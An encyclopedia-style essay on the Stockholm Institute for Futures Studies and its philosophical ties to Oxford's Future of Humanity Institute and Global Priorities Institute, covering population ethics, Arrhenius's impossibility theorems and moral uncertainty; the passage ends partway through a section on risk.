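# The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and Its Ties to Oxford's Longtermist Research Centres

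## The Stockholm institute, the Oxford centres and the ethics of population size

The Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier, or IFFS) is an independent research foundation in Stockholm that studies long-term questions about society, including climate change, democracy and new technology. In philosophy, it shared staff, workshops and publications with two research centres at the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which closed in July 2025. Their interests overlapped most in population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes and choices that differ in how many people exist and who they are.

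IFFS began as a Swedish government secretariat for futures studies. The government set it up in 1973, at first within the Prime Minister's Office, a year after a government working group under the politician Alva Myrdal reported on the subject. The secretariat became a foundation in 1987. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *About us*, the government still appoints the nine board members and pays a subsidy, while research councils and public authorities provide the rest of the funding. The board appoints a director, who writes a research programme and then heads it for four to six years, so the institute's subjects depend a good deal on who holds the post. Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor of practical philosophy whose main field is population ethics, has been director since November 2014.

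The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, with three years of funding from the donor James Martin. According to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the aim was to let a few philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists work on big-picture questions about human civilisation without the usual academic pressures. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, became a second theme, and from about 2010 artificial intelligence became the leading one. FHI's best-known researchers included Toby Ord, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg himself.

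FHI developed within and alongside another Oxford body, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and shared offices with it. In *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics*, the text of a 2015 talk, Arrhenius (2018) recalled working at the Uehiro Centre for a couple of years while the philosopher Julian Savulescu was setting it up. His post was not at FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its founding director. It described its mission as work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. It was a more conventional academic body than FHI, with philosophers, economists and psychologists publishing in the journals of their own disciplines. Its philosophers included William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas.

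### What extinction would cost

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that, without extinction, other people will outlive them. The value of that difference, and so how bad extinction would be apart from the deaths, depends on one's population axiology, that is, on how one ranks the goodness of outcomes that differ in the number of people and in their welfare.

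Suppose that 100 billion people have lived or are alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If humanity survives, another 1,000 billion people will live at the same level. To isolate the effect on future people, suppose also that extinction would not make anyone alive today worse off.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Survival raises the total from 5,000 billion to 55,000 billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth one per cent of the 50,000 billion at stake, or 500 billion units. That equals ten billion whole lives at level 50, more than everyone now alive. Bostrom made the same kind of calculation in 2013 with far larger numbers. He argued that even if an estimate of 10^52 future lives has only a one per cent chance of being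 correct, cutting the risk by a tiny fraction of a percentage point outweighs billions of present lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite his case and call such reasoning an argument from astronomical scale.

The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person. In the example, the average is 50 with or without the future generations, so their existence makes no difference. If future people had a welfare of 60 instead, survival would raise the average to about 59. At 40, it would lower the average to about 41, and extinction would be the better outcome. The ranking therefore depends on how future lives compare with the lives that nobody can now affect. Tarsney and Thomas include past people in this group, and perhaps wild animals and distant aliens.

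They also found that the number of lives added can still matter under average utilitarianism. If n lives at welfare level w are added to N unaffected lives with average welfare b, the average changes by n(w − b)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − b)/N, which is proportional to n. An average utilitarian who believes in a huge background population, and expects future lives to be better than its average, therefore has much the same reason as a total utilitarian to want a great many future people.

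On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so creating happy people adds no value in itself. On a strict version, the 1,000 billion future lives add nothing, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, grants that extinction would not be so bad on such an approach. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of many present decisions. The summary maintains that the case for it survives, since there are other ways to improve the far future than preventing extinction.

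Both sides found the person-affecting answer hard to hold. In a Cambridge talk, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) compared a "dismissive" view of extinction with a "serious" one and favoured the serious one. Arrhenius argued against a related idea, that adding people makes the world neither better nor worse. If adding 1,000 billion people at welfare level 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same number at level 10, then the two results are equally good, yet surely the first is better. Arrhenius doubts that many people hold the idea in this form. He thinks they hold the Asymmetry, the view that miserable lives count against creating people but happy lives do not count in favour.

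Population axiology may also leave out some reasons to prevent extinction. Fanciullo's *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks there are reasons beyond the goodness of future lives. But if future lives count at all, their number matters. The total view is the simplest way to count them, though its other implications are a problem.

### The Repugnant Conclusion, step by step

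In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The total view implies it, since enough small amounts add up to more than any large one. The conclusion is hard to reject because an argument involving three populations also leads to it without assuming the total view.

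| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | 1,100 million | 1.1 |
| Z | 1,000 million at 2 | 2,000 million | 2 |

Everyone in population A is slightly better off in A+, which also includes newcomers whose lives are only just worth living. A+ is therefore better according to a principle that Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, calls Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone who already exists while adding any number of people with positive welfare makes a population better. A person-affecting theorist would find it hard to object to this ranking. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, observes that A+ is better whether or not one counts the newcomers' interests, because the original million gain in either case.

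Z has the same number of people as A+, but its welfare is perfectly equally distributed and higher both in total and on average. Z is therefore better than A+ under the principle of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Anyone who rejected this principle would have to hold that equality can make things worse.

The last step uses transitivity. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. So a population of a thousand million at level 2 is better than a population of a million at level 100. The argument also works with other figures. With Z at level 2, any added group of more than 99 million is large enough, and if people in A are happier or lives in Z are drearier, adding more people is enough.

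Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have suggested giving up transitivity. One could then believe that Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z. Huemer replies with a money pump: someone with such circular preferences will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they had at the start. Arrhenius objects that when all three options are available, none is at least as good as every alternative, so on ordinary consequentialism every choice is wrong. He also argues that the paradoxes can be rebuilt as claims about what people ought to do, without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

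Others, including Huemer, accept the conclusion. Huemer distrusts the intuition against it for two reasons. People asked to compare A and Z tend to imagine which world they would rather live in, and all large numbers feel alike beyond a certain size. Both reasons seem fair, and they weaken the case against Z. The total view may still be unattractive in other respects, which Arrhenius's theorems address.

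### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius (2000), in his Uppsala dissertation, set out a number of weak conditions for an acceptable population theory and proved that no theory meets them all. Such a proof is an impossibility theorem. He has produced six in all. One of the strongest is in Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, and it has five conditions, each with the proviso that other things are equal:

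- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** There is some number of people such that lifting them all from very low positive welfare to very high welfare is at least enough to make up for a slight loss to one other person, at whatever level that person lives.
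- **Non-Elitism.** Take one person at some level and enough people at a lower level. Putting all of them at a level just below the first person's is at least as good.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of lives, at some negative level, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population already exists, there is some group with excellent lives, and some number of horrible lives, such that adding the first is at least as good as adding the second together with any number of lives barely worth living.

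No population axiology satisfies all five conditions. This result does not require the ranking to be complete, so treating some populations as incomparable does not avoid it. In outline, the proof repeats the small exchanges that the second and third conditions permit. Each exchange makes up for a slight loss with gains elsewhere, which seems harmless. But by transitivity, a chain of these exchanges compensates for any number of very bad lives, and in combination with the other conditions this leads to a contradiction.

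The total view violates the last condition. A million excellent lives at welfare level 100 total 100 million units, while a million horrible lives at −100 and 201 million lives at 1 total 101 million. Enough lives at 1 can outweigh any number of horrible lives. The average view violates Weak Non-Sadism. If a million people are at 100, adding a thousand people at −50 lowers the average to about 99.9, while adding a million people at 10 lowers it to 55. The average view therefore favours adding the suffering people, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

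An impossibility theorem shows only that at least one of its conditions must be rejected, so it is more forceful when each condition is hard to reject. Weaker conditions are harder to reject because they rule out less. One condition is logically weaker than another if it follows from the other but not the reverse. If a theorem's conditions are strong, someone can reject one and keep the milder idea behind it, but they can't do this when the milder idea is itself one of the conflicting conditions.

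Earlier theorems all assumed that an acceptable theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so they posed no problem for people who accept it. Arrhenius turned to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any very happy population and any number of lives in agony, there is a better population made up of those lives in agony and a mass of lives barely worth living. Avoiding this conclusion is a weaker requirement, since someone who gives suffering extra weight can accept the original and still reject the new version. The Weak Quality Addition condition is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it has the same appeal.

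Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, adds that the result applies to every moral theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal, not only to utilitarianism. In Oxford, Greaves (2017) read the theorems in much the same way in *Population axiology*, suggesting that choosing an axiology means choosing which intuition to give up. The two specialists knew the same literature, and their agreement does not by itself amount to collaboration.

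### Is the problem as hard as it looks?

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2024) thinks that largely correct answers in population ethics appeared decades ago and have received too little attention. One is Clark Wolf's 1997 theory, which ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. Knutsson himself holds that there is no positive welfare, that adding people never makes things better in itself, and that the best possible population size is zero.

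On that view, the theorems lose their force. Two of the six compare higher with lower positive welfare, and the other four rely on General Non-Extreme Priority or a close relative of it. This condition implies that lowering one person's welfare from −80 to −81 does not make the outcome worse if it raises enough other people from 1 to 100. Knutsson considers that trade immoral, so he has no reason to want a theory that allows it. He suspects that self-selection hides how contestable such conditions are, since people who think the questions are settled seldom build careers on them. He also accuses longtermist circles of steering newcomers towards the total view. Even if all these charges were true, they concern how the field works and would not make the conditions false.

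Knutsson is right about the logic. Arrhenius had already conceded in his dissertation that many of his conditions would lose their relevance if no lives were worth living, though he called that idea implausible. Arrhenius also claimed too much when he wrote in 2017 that everyone seems to agree on the conditions, since Knutsson does not and presumes that Wolf and several others would not either. Part of Knutsson's position also has some support from Oxford. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument from plausible principles that suffering of some depth cannot be compensated for by any amount of well-being.

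The best reply is that Knutsson gives up one of the five conditions, as the theorem shows everyone must, and that on his resulting axiology a future of 1,000 billion people, each contented but for a single headache, is worse in itself than a future with nobody in it. He accepts that an empty world is best. Anyone who thinks that a good life is worth something, and that great benefits to many people can sometimes make up for a slight harm to another, cannot adopt his solution and still faces the contradiction. His view also leaves open whether very many mild pains can be worse than a few horrible ones, although Knutsson doubts that much depends on the answer.

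In Stockholm, Arrhenius has a more modest approach. His hunch is that practical decisions may not need a full theory, only a few principles that hardly anybody disputes, such as that it is better for people to be better off, or that one should not increase the number who suffer. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* explores the related possibility that, given the actual facts, all axiologies may favour the same climate policy. Extinction is a much less promising case. In the example of the 1,000 billion future lives, survival makes no existing person better off and adds nobody who suffers, so neither of Arrhenius's principles applies. Survival is still an enormous gain on the total view, but no gain on the average view or the strict person-affecting view.

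## 2014 to 2023: shared staff, visits and workshops

Before she became director of GPI, Greaves led a project on population ethics at FHI, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research foundation. Bostrom and Teruji Thomas were on the team, and earlier members included Toby Ord, Theron Pummer and Simon Beard. The project aimed to compare the candidate axiologies again in light of the impossibility theorems. Its members also thought that public debates relied on unexamined assumptions about population ethics. Their examples were climate policy and healthcare priorities, which is a little surprising at a centre where existential risk was a main theme.

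Greaves, Thomas and Beard went to Stockholm for a two-day workshop at IFFS in October 2015. The programme, which Stockholm University published, had eight talks, each with a commentator. Greaves opened with a paper on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Arrhenius then spoke about superiority, the idea that enough of one good can outweigh any amount of a lesser one, and Thomas commented. Beard commented on a talk about personal identity and well-being by Tim Campbell of IFFS. The next morning, Campbell commented on Beard's paper, which asked whether the lifetime well-being of persons is all that matters in population axiology. Thomas gave the last talk, on indeterminacy and repugnance. Bostrom was neither a speaker nor a commentator.

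A commentator has to study a paper and prepare a reply, so this was closer contact than sitting in the same audience. *Hilary Greaves' home page* lists a later paper with the same title as her Stockholm talk, "Comparing existence and nonexistence", in a 2022 volume on Parfit's legacy that Campbell co-edited.

### Greaves on extinction and population size

Six months after the workshop, Greaves gave her talk defending the "serious" view of extinction at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Much of it argued against person-affecting views. She considered three ways to make precise the idea that adding people is neutral. The first is that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, which fails for the reason Arrhenius gave. The second is that outcomes with different numbers of people are never comparable, but a million extremely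 happy lives are surely better than a million and one extremely miserable ones. The third is that only the welfare of people who exist now counts, but then a blissful future would be no better than a hellish one.

Midway through the talk, Greaves called the person-affecting approach "arguably" discredited, but in her conclusions she said without qualification that no coherent version exists. She had not shown this, because the failure of three versions does not mean that every version must fail.

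She then asked whether people who accept the total view should want a smaller population today. They value additional lives, but a larger population now could mean far fewer lives later if it makes extinction more likely. Greaves assumed that most existential risks come from advances in science and technology, and that good institutions reduce them. More people probably means faster science, but institutions need time to develop, however many people there are. If doubling the population doubled the speed of science, a dangerous technology that would have arrived in a hundred years would arrive in fifty, and institutions would have half as long to prepare.

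Greaves concluded that even the total view gives some reason to favour a smaller population, though not a conclusive one. Population size also affects consumption per head, for example, which she thought could raise or lower the risk of extinction. The argument is speculative, but it connected extinction risk with a question the Stockholm group was studying because of climate change. In September 2019 she spoke at an IFFS workshop on population and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

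### Contracts and visits

By then Greaves was also working for IFFS. From 2018 to 2023 the institute ran a research programme called Climate Ethics and Future Generations, with a grant of SEK 40.93 million from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences. The figure comes from the institute's 2022 activity report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2022*. Arrhenius led the programme, with the philosopher Krister Bykvist and the political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström as his deputies. The programme covered population ethics, climate justice, and practical questions such as how to act when one does not know which moral theory is correct (moral uncertainty).

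The three leaders evaluated the programme for its funder in June 2021, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. By then they had organised 20 workshops and two conferences and hosted more than 150 visiting speakers. They also counted 203 published or forthcoming papers, but some of these were under way before the programme began, so the total overstates what the grant produced.

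The evaluation lists everyone who drew a salary from the programme. The three most relevant to the ties with Oxford are Greaves; Ralf Bader, an Oxford philosopher who had also spoken at the 2015 workshop; and Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher then at the University of York. The table gives their contracts as a share of a full-time post.

| Year | Greaves | Bader | Gustafsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20%, from July | 20%, from July | 20%, from September |
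| 2019 | 20% | 100%, September to December | 20% |
| 2020 | 10% | none | 20% |
| 2021 | 10% | none | none |

For at least three years, Greaves was both the director of GPI and a part-time employee of IFFS. Over the four years, including an estimate for 2021, the programme paid her a total of about half of one year's full-time salary, while Campbell received three quarters of a full-time salary every year. These contracts were with individuals and did not make GPI a partner in the programme. The programme's leaders reported that they had transferred no funds to other beneficiaries, although their accounts include about SEK 608,000 in invoiced salary costs without naming the employers.

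Bader's posts are weaker evidence of a tie with the longtermist centres, because the Institute for Futures Studies listed him under the University of Oxford, not GPI or FHI. He had taught a graduate class on value theory with Greaves in 2014, and he spent the last four months of 2019 in Stockholm. He and Bykvist began to study whether amounts of value can be understood like lengths or weights, which might help people compare the stakes under different moral theories.

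In June 2021 Gustafsson was on a long visit to GPI, where several other members of the programme had also spent time. Orri Stefánsson, a philosopher in the programme who works on decisions under risk, gave two talks at GPI in the summer of 2019, one of them at its second workshop on longtermism. That September he went to CSER and asked whether the precautionary principle is a plausible guide to managing existential risk. His research suggested that it is not. He had argued that any precise version conflicts with compelling requirements of rationality.

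CSER researchers visited Stockholm as well. Beard, by then at Cambridge, came for a week in May 2018 and returned with Luke Kemp in the autumn of 2019. He also took part in a workshop on climate change and animals in December 2020. The link with CSER thus depended partly on Beard, who had first met the Stockholm group as a member of FHI's project.

### Workshops on uncertainty and non-identity

The programme's workshops brought the two sides together more often than its contracts did. In December 2018 it held a workshop on population ethics and uncertainty, whose 13 speakers included Greaves and Christian Tarsney from GPI and Arrhenius, Bykvist, Campbell and Stefánsson from the Stockholm side. The subject was important to both groups because nobody knows how many people will live in the future or how well they will live. A ranking of populations whose size and welfare are certain is therefore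 of limited use for decisions about climate change or extinction. A decision-maker also has to choose between prospects, each of which assigns probabilities to several possible populations.

Campbell organised another workshop in February 2020, on the non-identity problem. The problem arises because large policies affect who is born, as well as how well people live. Suppose that people living in a country in 200 years will have a welfare of 40 if it burns its coal now and 80 if it conserves it. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after 200 years the two possible populations have nobody in common. The people with a welfare of 40 cannot say that conservation would have been better for them, because they would then never have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so burning the coal is not worse than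 conserving it.

Members of the programme tried several solutions. The American philosopher Melinda Roberts argued that the problem becomes manageable if one considers people's chances of coming into existence. For instance, if a particular person is about as likely to be born under either policy, conservation gives that person better prospects. Bykvist and Campbell defended the view that one can harm people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This seems most helpful where future lives are bad, and it is less clear how it helps with the people at 40, whose lives are good.

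Thomas was the only one of the 20 participants from GPI, so the workshop was hardly a joint event of IFFS and GPI. Jeff McMahan, an Oxford moral philosopher, also attended, as did Simon Knutsson, then at Stockholm University, whose objections to the impossibility theorems come from outside both camps.

Counting affiliations can also understate the contact, because participant lists often give only a university. Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, is listed under the University of Oxford for a November 2020 workshop on democracy and future generations. He and William MacAskill also attended a February 2021 symposium on *Moral Uncertainty*, the book they wrote with Bykvist.

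### Greaves's visiting professorship

In 2021 IFFS tried to bring Greaves to Stockholm for a longer stay. It applied to the Swedish Research Council, a government agency, for a Kerstin Hesselgren visiting professorship, a one-year post for a prominent female researcher from abroad. IFFS wrote in the application that she would build closer connections with Swedish researchers and continue her work on longtermism. The application was still pending that June, when IFFS listed it in its evaluation.

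Greaves became a visiting professor at IFFS in 2022–23, but this grant did not pay for it. The council chooses each holder two years ahead. It had already given the 2022 post to Jack Halberstam, a professor of gender studies who went mainly to Lund University, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Kerstin Hesselgren visiting professorship* (2020). The 2023 post went to the political scientist Mona Lena Krook, who chose Uppsala, according to the council's *Kerstin Hesselgren visiting professorship* (2021).

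The National Philanthropic Trust gave SEK 2.11 million for a project called "Longtermism", led by Greaves. The trust is an American charity that manages funds on behalf of donors, so the original donor may have been someone else. The activity report dates the project from 2022 to 2024, but *Longtermism*, the Institute for Futures Studies' page about the completed project, lists 2023 as the end date. Greaves was to do philosophical research on strong longtermism and work with researchers from other disciplines during her stay.

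This was the most direct link between IFFS and longtermism in these years, since IFFS was now hosting research on the subject under its own name. The link with GPI was weaker than it appears. Greaves gives the dates of her GPI directorship as 2017 to 2022, so she stepped down in the year the visiting professorship began. In May 2023 she described her recent interests as artificial intelligence and whether every plausible moral theory needs something close to an axiology.

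Others at the institute also worked on longtermism, though not always with sympathy for its conclusions. Joe Roussos, a philosopher at IFFS, had a grant from Longview Philanthropy to study longtermism's rational foundations. In September 2022 Katie Steele, an Australian member of the climate programme, gave a seminar there on whether one can avoid longtermism's more counterintuitive conclusions by denying that additional good lives make the world better. Steele (2022) explained in *Neutrality about creating good lives: No panacea for longtermism* that this denial blocks the claim that enough expected future lives can make up for any deterioration in present ones.

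### Climate ethics in Stockholm, existential risk in Gothenburg

In 2019 the Institute for Futures Studies' *Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* called the institute an international hub for climate ethics research. Two years later the institute described itself as "the world's leading hub". As evidence, the program's leaders cited their network and the researchers who now came to Stockholm with their own funding. They were assessing their own work for their funder, and they did not compare the institute with its competitors.

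Even taken at face value, the claim was about climate ethics. None of the 20 workshops had extinction or existential risk in its title, and many covered topics such as corrective justice, green growth and public attitudes to climate policy. The leaders did count Greaves's *The Case for Longtermism* among the programme's results in 2019, saying she "demonstrates" that policies should be judged by their expected effects over the very long run. That was generous, because the argument is controversial and was also central to her work at GPI. In 2021 they cited the paper more cautiously, as the basis for a new research question about whether cost-benefit analyses of climate change neglect the far future. The programme came closest to existential risk in a grant application by the IFFS philosopher Karim Jebari, who wanted to study how warming of six degrees or more might lead to a global collapse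 of civilisation.

The final conference, in September 2023, had no speaker from GPI or FHI. John Broome came from Oxford, and Gustafsson had moved to the University of Texas. By then the programme had expanded beyond purely philosophical work. One talk presented an experiment by the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother with Campbell, Bykvist and Arrhenius, in which members of the public compared imaginary futures in a version of the argument that leads from A to Z. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Final Conference, 6–8 September 2023 Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), most people preferred a small population with very good lives to the same population plus many people with lives barely worth living. They also preferred it to a large, equal population with higher total wellbeing but a lower average. This suggests that most people would reject the argument's first step.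 But because the original people in the experiment gained nothing from the additions, the result does not show that people would reject Dominance Addition, on which the original people also become better off.

The Swedish gathering that focused on existential risk took place in Gothenburg rather than Stockholm. In the autumn of 2017, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg hosted a two-month guest programme on the subject, with daily seminars. According to *Guest Editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019), Sandberg, then at FHI, was the programme's scientific leader, and the Chalmers mathematician Olle Häggström was its chief local organiser. Häggström and Rhodes presented the programme as an attempt to help existential risk become an academic discipline in its own right.

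At the opening workshop, Stuart Armstrong of FHI spoke on methods for making AI safe, Catherine Rhodes of CSER spoke on international governance, and Jebari gave a talk called "Resetting the tape of history". Sandberg (2017) wrote that participants had challenged the assumption that caring about existential risk requires wanting as many future people as possible. He thought more modest aims for the future also give reasons to reduce the risk. Rhodes and Häggström later edited ten papers for a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. CSER lists 14 authors for one of these papers, on the long-term trajectories of civilisation, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Häggström but not Jebari.

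IFFS announced the programme in a news item, *Existential risk to humanity*, and linked to a recording in which Häggström, Sandberg and Jebari discussed the programme and the threat of nuclear war. But IFFS presented the programme as an event at the University of Gothenburg, and neither Sandberg nor Häggström and Rhodes named IFFS as an organiser.

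## 2017 to 2022: joint work on moral uncertainty, risk and the Repugnant Conclusion

The impossibility theorems show that every population axiology has some implication that is hard to believe, which gives people reason to doubt their own. Governments and donors still have to make decisions that affect how many people will live. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) asked how to make such decisions without knowing which axiology is correct.

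They began with the usual rule for uncertainty about facts. A cyclist may think the chance of theft on a given day is below five per cent and still lock the bicycle, because losing it would be far worse than the trouble of locking it. The same rule can cover uncertainty about moral theories. An option's expected moral value is the sum of its values on each theory, each multiplied by one's credence in that theory (one's degree of belief, from 0 to 1). A theory that is probably false can therefore determine which option to choose, if much more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals.

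### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord showed that the total view gains this kind of influence as populations grow. Suppose one could add a person with a welfare of 10 to a population whose average is 50. On the total view, the addition is worth 10 units, however many people there already are. On the average view, it is a loss of about 0.4 in a population of 100, but only 0.00004 in a population of a million. So for any fixed nonzero credence in the total view, adding the person has the higher expected value once the population is large enough.

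Someone who divides their credence between the total and average views ends up siding with the total view in large populations. Some philosophers had wanted the opposite. Their "variable value" theories value new lives roughly as the total view does when few people exist, and roughly as the average view does when many exist.

In their extinction example, Greaves and Ord assumed that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people in each century, or 70 trillion in all. They also assumed that the present generation could cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. On the total view, this would gain 700 million lives and lose the equivalent of seven million, a net gain of 693 million. On a person-affecting view, it would be a net loss of seven million. The gain is 99 times the loss, so the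 sacrifice has positive expected value for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about one per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, they estimated a ratio of gain to loss of 100 million to one.

The view that prevails can also be a critical-level theory, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed level, usually a positive one. On these theories, as on the total view, the number of lives matters without limit. Credence in several of them has the same effect as credence in a single theory with an averaged level. If someone has equal credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and in a theory with a critical level of 120, the averaged level is 60. Future lives at 50 would then count as losses, and large numbers of them would count against preventing extinction. Greaves and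 Ord thought it reasonable to suppose that future lives would be above any plausible averaged level. They left out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, including Ralf Bader's, because they had little idea how to handle such theories in general.

### A book with authors on both sides

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a very similar rule as their default. They apply it to an option's "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which can include reasons other than the goodness of outcomes.

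| Theory | Credence | Value of the act | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1% | +50,000 | +500 |
| Person-affecting view | 99% | −100 | −99 |
| Expected value | | | +401 |

Doing nothing is worth zero on both theories, so the rule favours the act even though the agent is 99 per cent sure that it makes things worse. The rule would still favour the act if the agent's credence in the total view were only 0.2 per cent.

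MacAskill and colleagues apply the rule only when each theory specifies how much better one option is than another and these amounts can be compared between theories. They treat theories that only rank the options like voters in an election. When theories specify amounts but share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues rescale the amounts so that the options' values have the same variance on each theory, then weight them by credence.

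The book is a documented collaboration between Oxford and Stockholm, though the two did not contribute equally. Most chapters partly rework MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, which cited unpublished work by Ord. The defence of the main rule comes largely from *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2020). Part of the opening chapter comes from Bykvist's earlier papers, and a chapter on whether moral judgements can be held with more or less certainty comes from his earlier work with Jonas Olson. The Institute for Futures Studies told its funder that the climate ethics programme had "generated" the book. This overstates the programme's role, since MacAskill finished his thesis in 2014 and the programme began in 2018.

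### Do the theories share a scale?

The figure of +401 assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other. If each unit on the person-affecting view were worth ten on the total view, the loss of 100 would become 1,000 and the expected value would fall to −490. Any conversion rate above about five makes the expected value negative, and the ratios of value within each theory do not determine the rate. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless, in which case the rule cannot be applied.

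One answer is to start from something the theories have in common. Benefits to people who already exist count on both the total view and the person-affecting view, so one can give those benefits the same value on both views and extend the scale from there. Greaves and Ord used this method for their extinction example.

Another method ignores what the theories are about and gives each the same range between its best and worst option. If the only options are the act and doing nothing, the difference between them counts as one unit on each theory. The sum is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the act ranks below doing nothing. The aim of treating theories equally is attractive, but the result can depend on which other options one includes. Greaves and Ord conceded that a low-credence theory is much less likely to prevail on methods of this kind, and that they could not predict the outcome in realistic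 cases.

Bykvist's work with Bader on amounts of value addresses the charge that comparing value across moral theories is meaningless. Two people who disagree about the length of a table are still talking about the same quantity, and the metre doesn't depend on either person's opinion. If amounts of value are like lengths, two moral theories can likewise assign different amounts of one quantity to the same outcome. Greaves and Ord discuss a similar idea, a universal scale, and point out that it explains how a comparison could be true or false but does not settle the conversion rate.

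Agreement about existing people is the best basis for the worked case, because the two theories differ only over whose welfare counts. It works less well for the average view. In a population of N people, giving one person an extra unit raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N, so the average must be multiplied by N for the average and total views to value that benefit equally. The loss from adding a person at 10 to a population at 50 then stays close to 40 units however large the population is, while the gain on the total view is still 10. Greaves and Ord's result for a single added person explicitly assumes that the scale does not change with population size, which this natural way of setting the scale violates. Their extinction result is more robust, since even on a rescaled average view the effect of a larger future population has an upper limit.

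### Can an extreme theory take over?

A small credence in an extreme enough theory can outweigh all other considerations. Suppose the agent in the worked case also has a one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which the act is worth −1 billion. That subtracts 1,000 from the expected value, turning +401 into −599. Greaves and Ord's own example is cruder: a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good should not determine anyone's decisions.

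They compared such cases with Pascal's Mugging, Bostrom's thought experiment in which a mugger promises an unimaginably large reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. However unlikely the promise is to be true, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Few people think they should stop insuring their homes, even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under one per cent. Greaves and Ord therefore thought that any repair to the rule should affect only absurdly small probabilities. Given the state of the debate, they held that nobody should have a credence much below one per cent in the total view and critical-level theories, so the case of extinction is more like insurance than like the mugging.

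The reply addresses the small credence in their example but not the small effect of the sacrifice, which reduces the risk of extinction by only one in 100,000. The chance that the total view is correct and the sacrifice prevents extinction is therefore about one in ten million, and most people do not insure against risks that small. Greaves and Ord also admitted that the rule leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion even for someone who is almost certain that the total view and similar views are false. They did not argue against readers who would rather give up the rule.

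Gustafsson, who worked for the IFFS programme, had already defended an alternative called My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman. On this view, people should follow the theory in which they have most credence, so in the worked case they should reject the act. Greaves and Ord objected that when credence is spread over many theories, the favourite might have only 10 per cent, and an agent who followed it could be doing something they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. Greaves later explored another alternative with Owen Cotton-Barratt, which treats the choice between theories as a bargaining problem.

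IFFS and the Australian National University (ANU) organised an online symposium on the book on 4 February 2021. According to IFFS's *Book symposium on Moral Uncertainty*, the commentators were Christian Barry, Katie Steele and Pamela Robinson from ANU, Christian Tarsney from GPI and Jeff Russell from the University of Southern California. The schedule gave half an hour to comments, ten minutes to the authors' replies and twenty minutes to discussion. MacAskill and colleagues had previously thanked Tarsney for especially detailed comments on the book.

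### Risk does not remove the paradoxes

In *Population ethics under risk*, a paper they had been presenting since 2017, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) showed that introducing probabilities does not provide an escape from the impossibility theorems. There had been some hope that it would, because the theorems do not cover risky choices and because, in game theory, some games have an equilibrium only if the players may choose at random.

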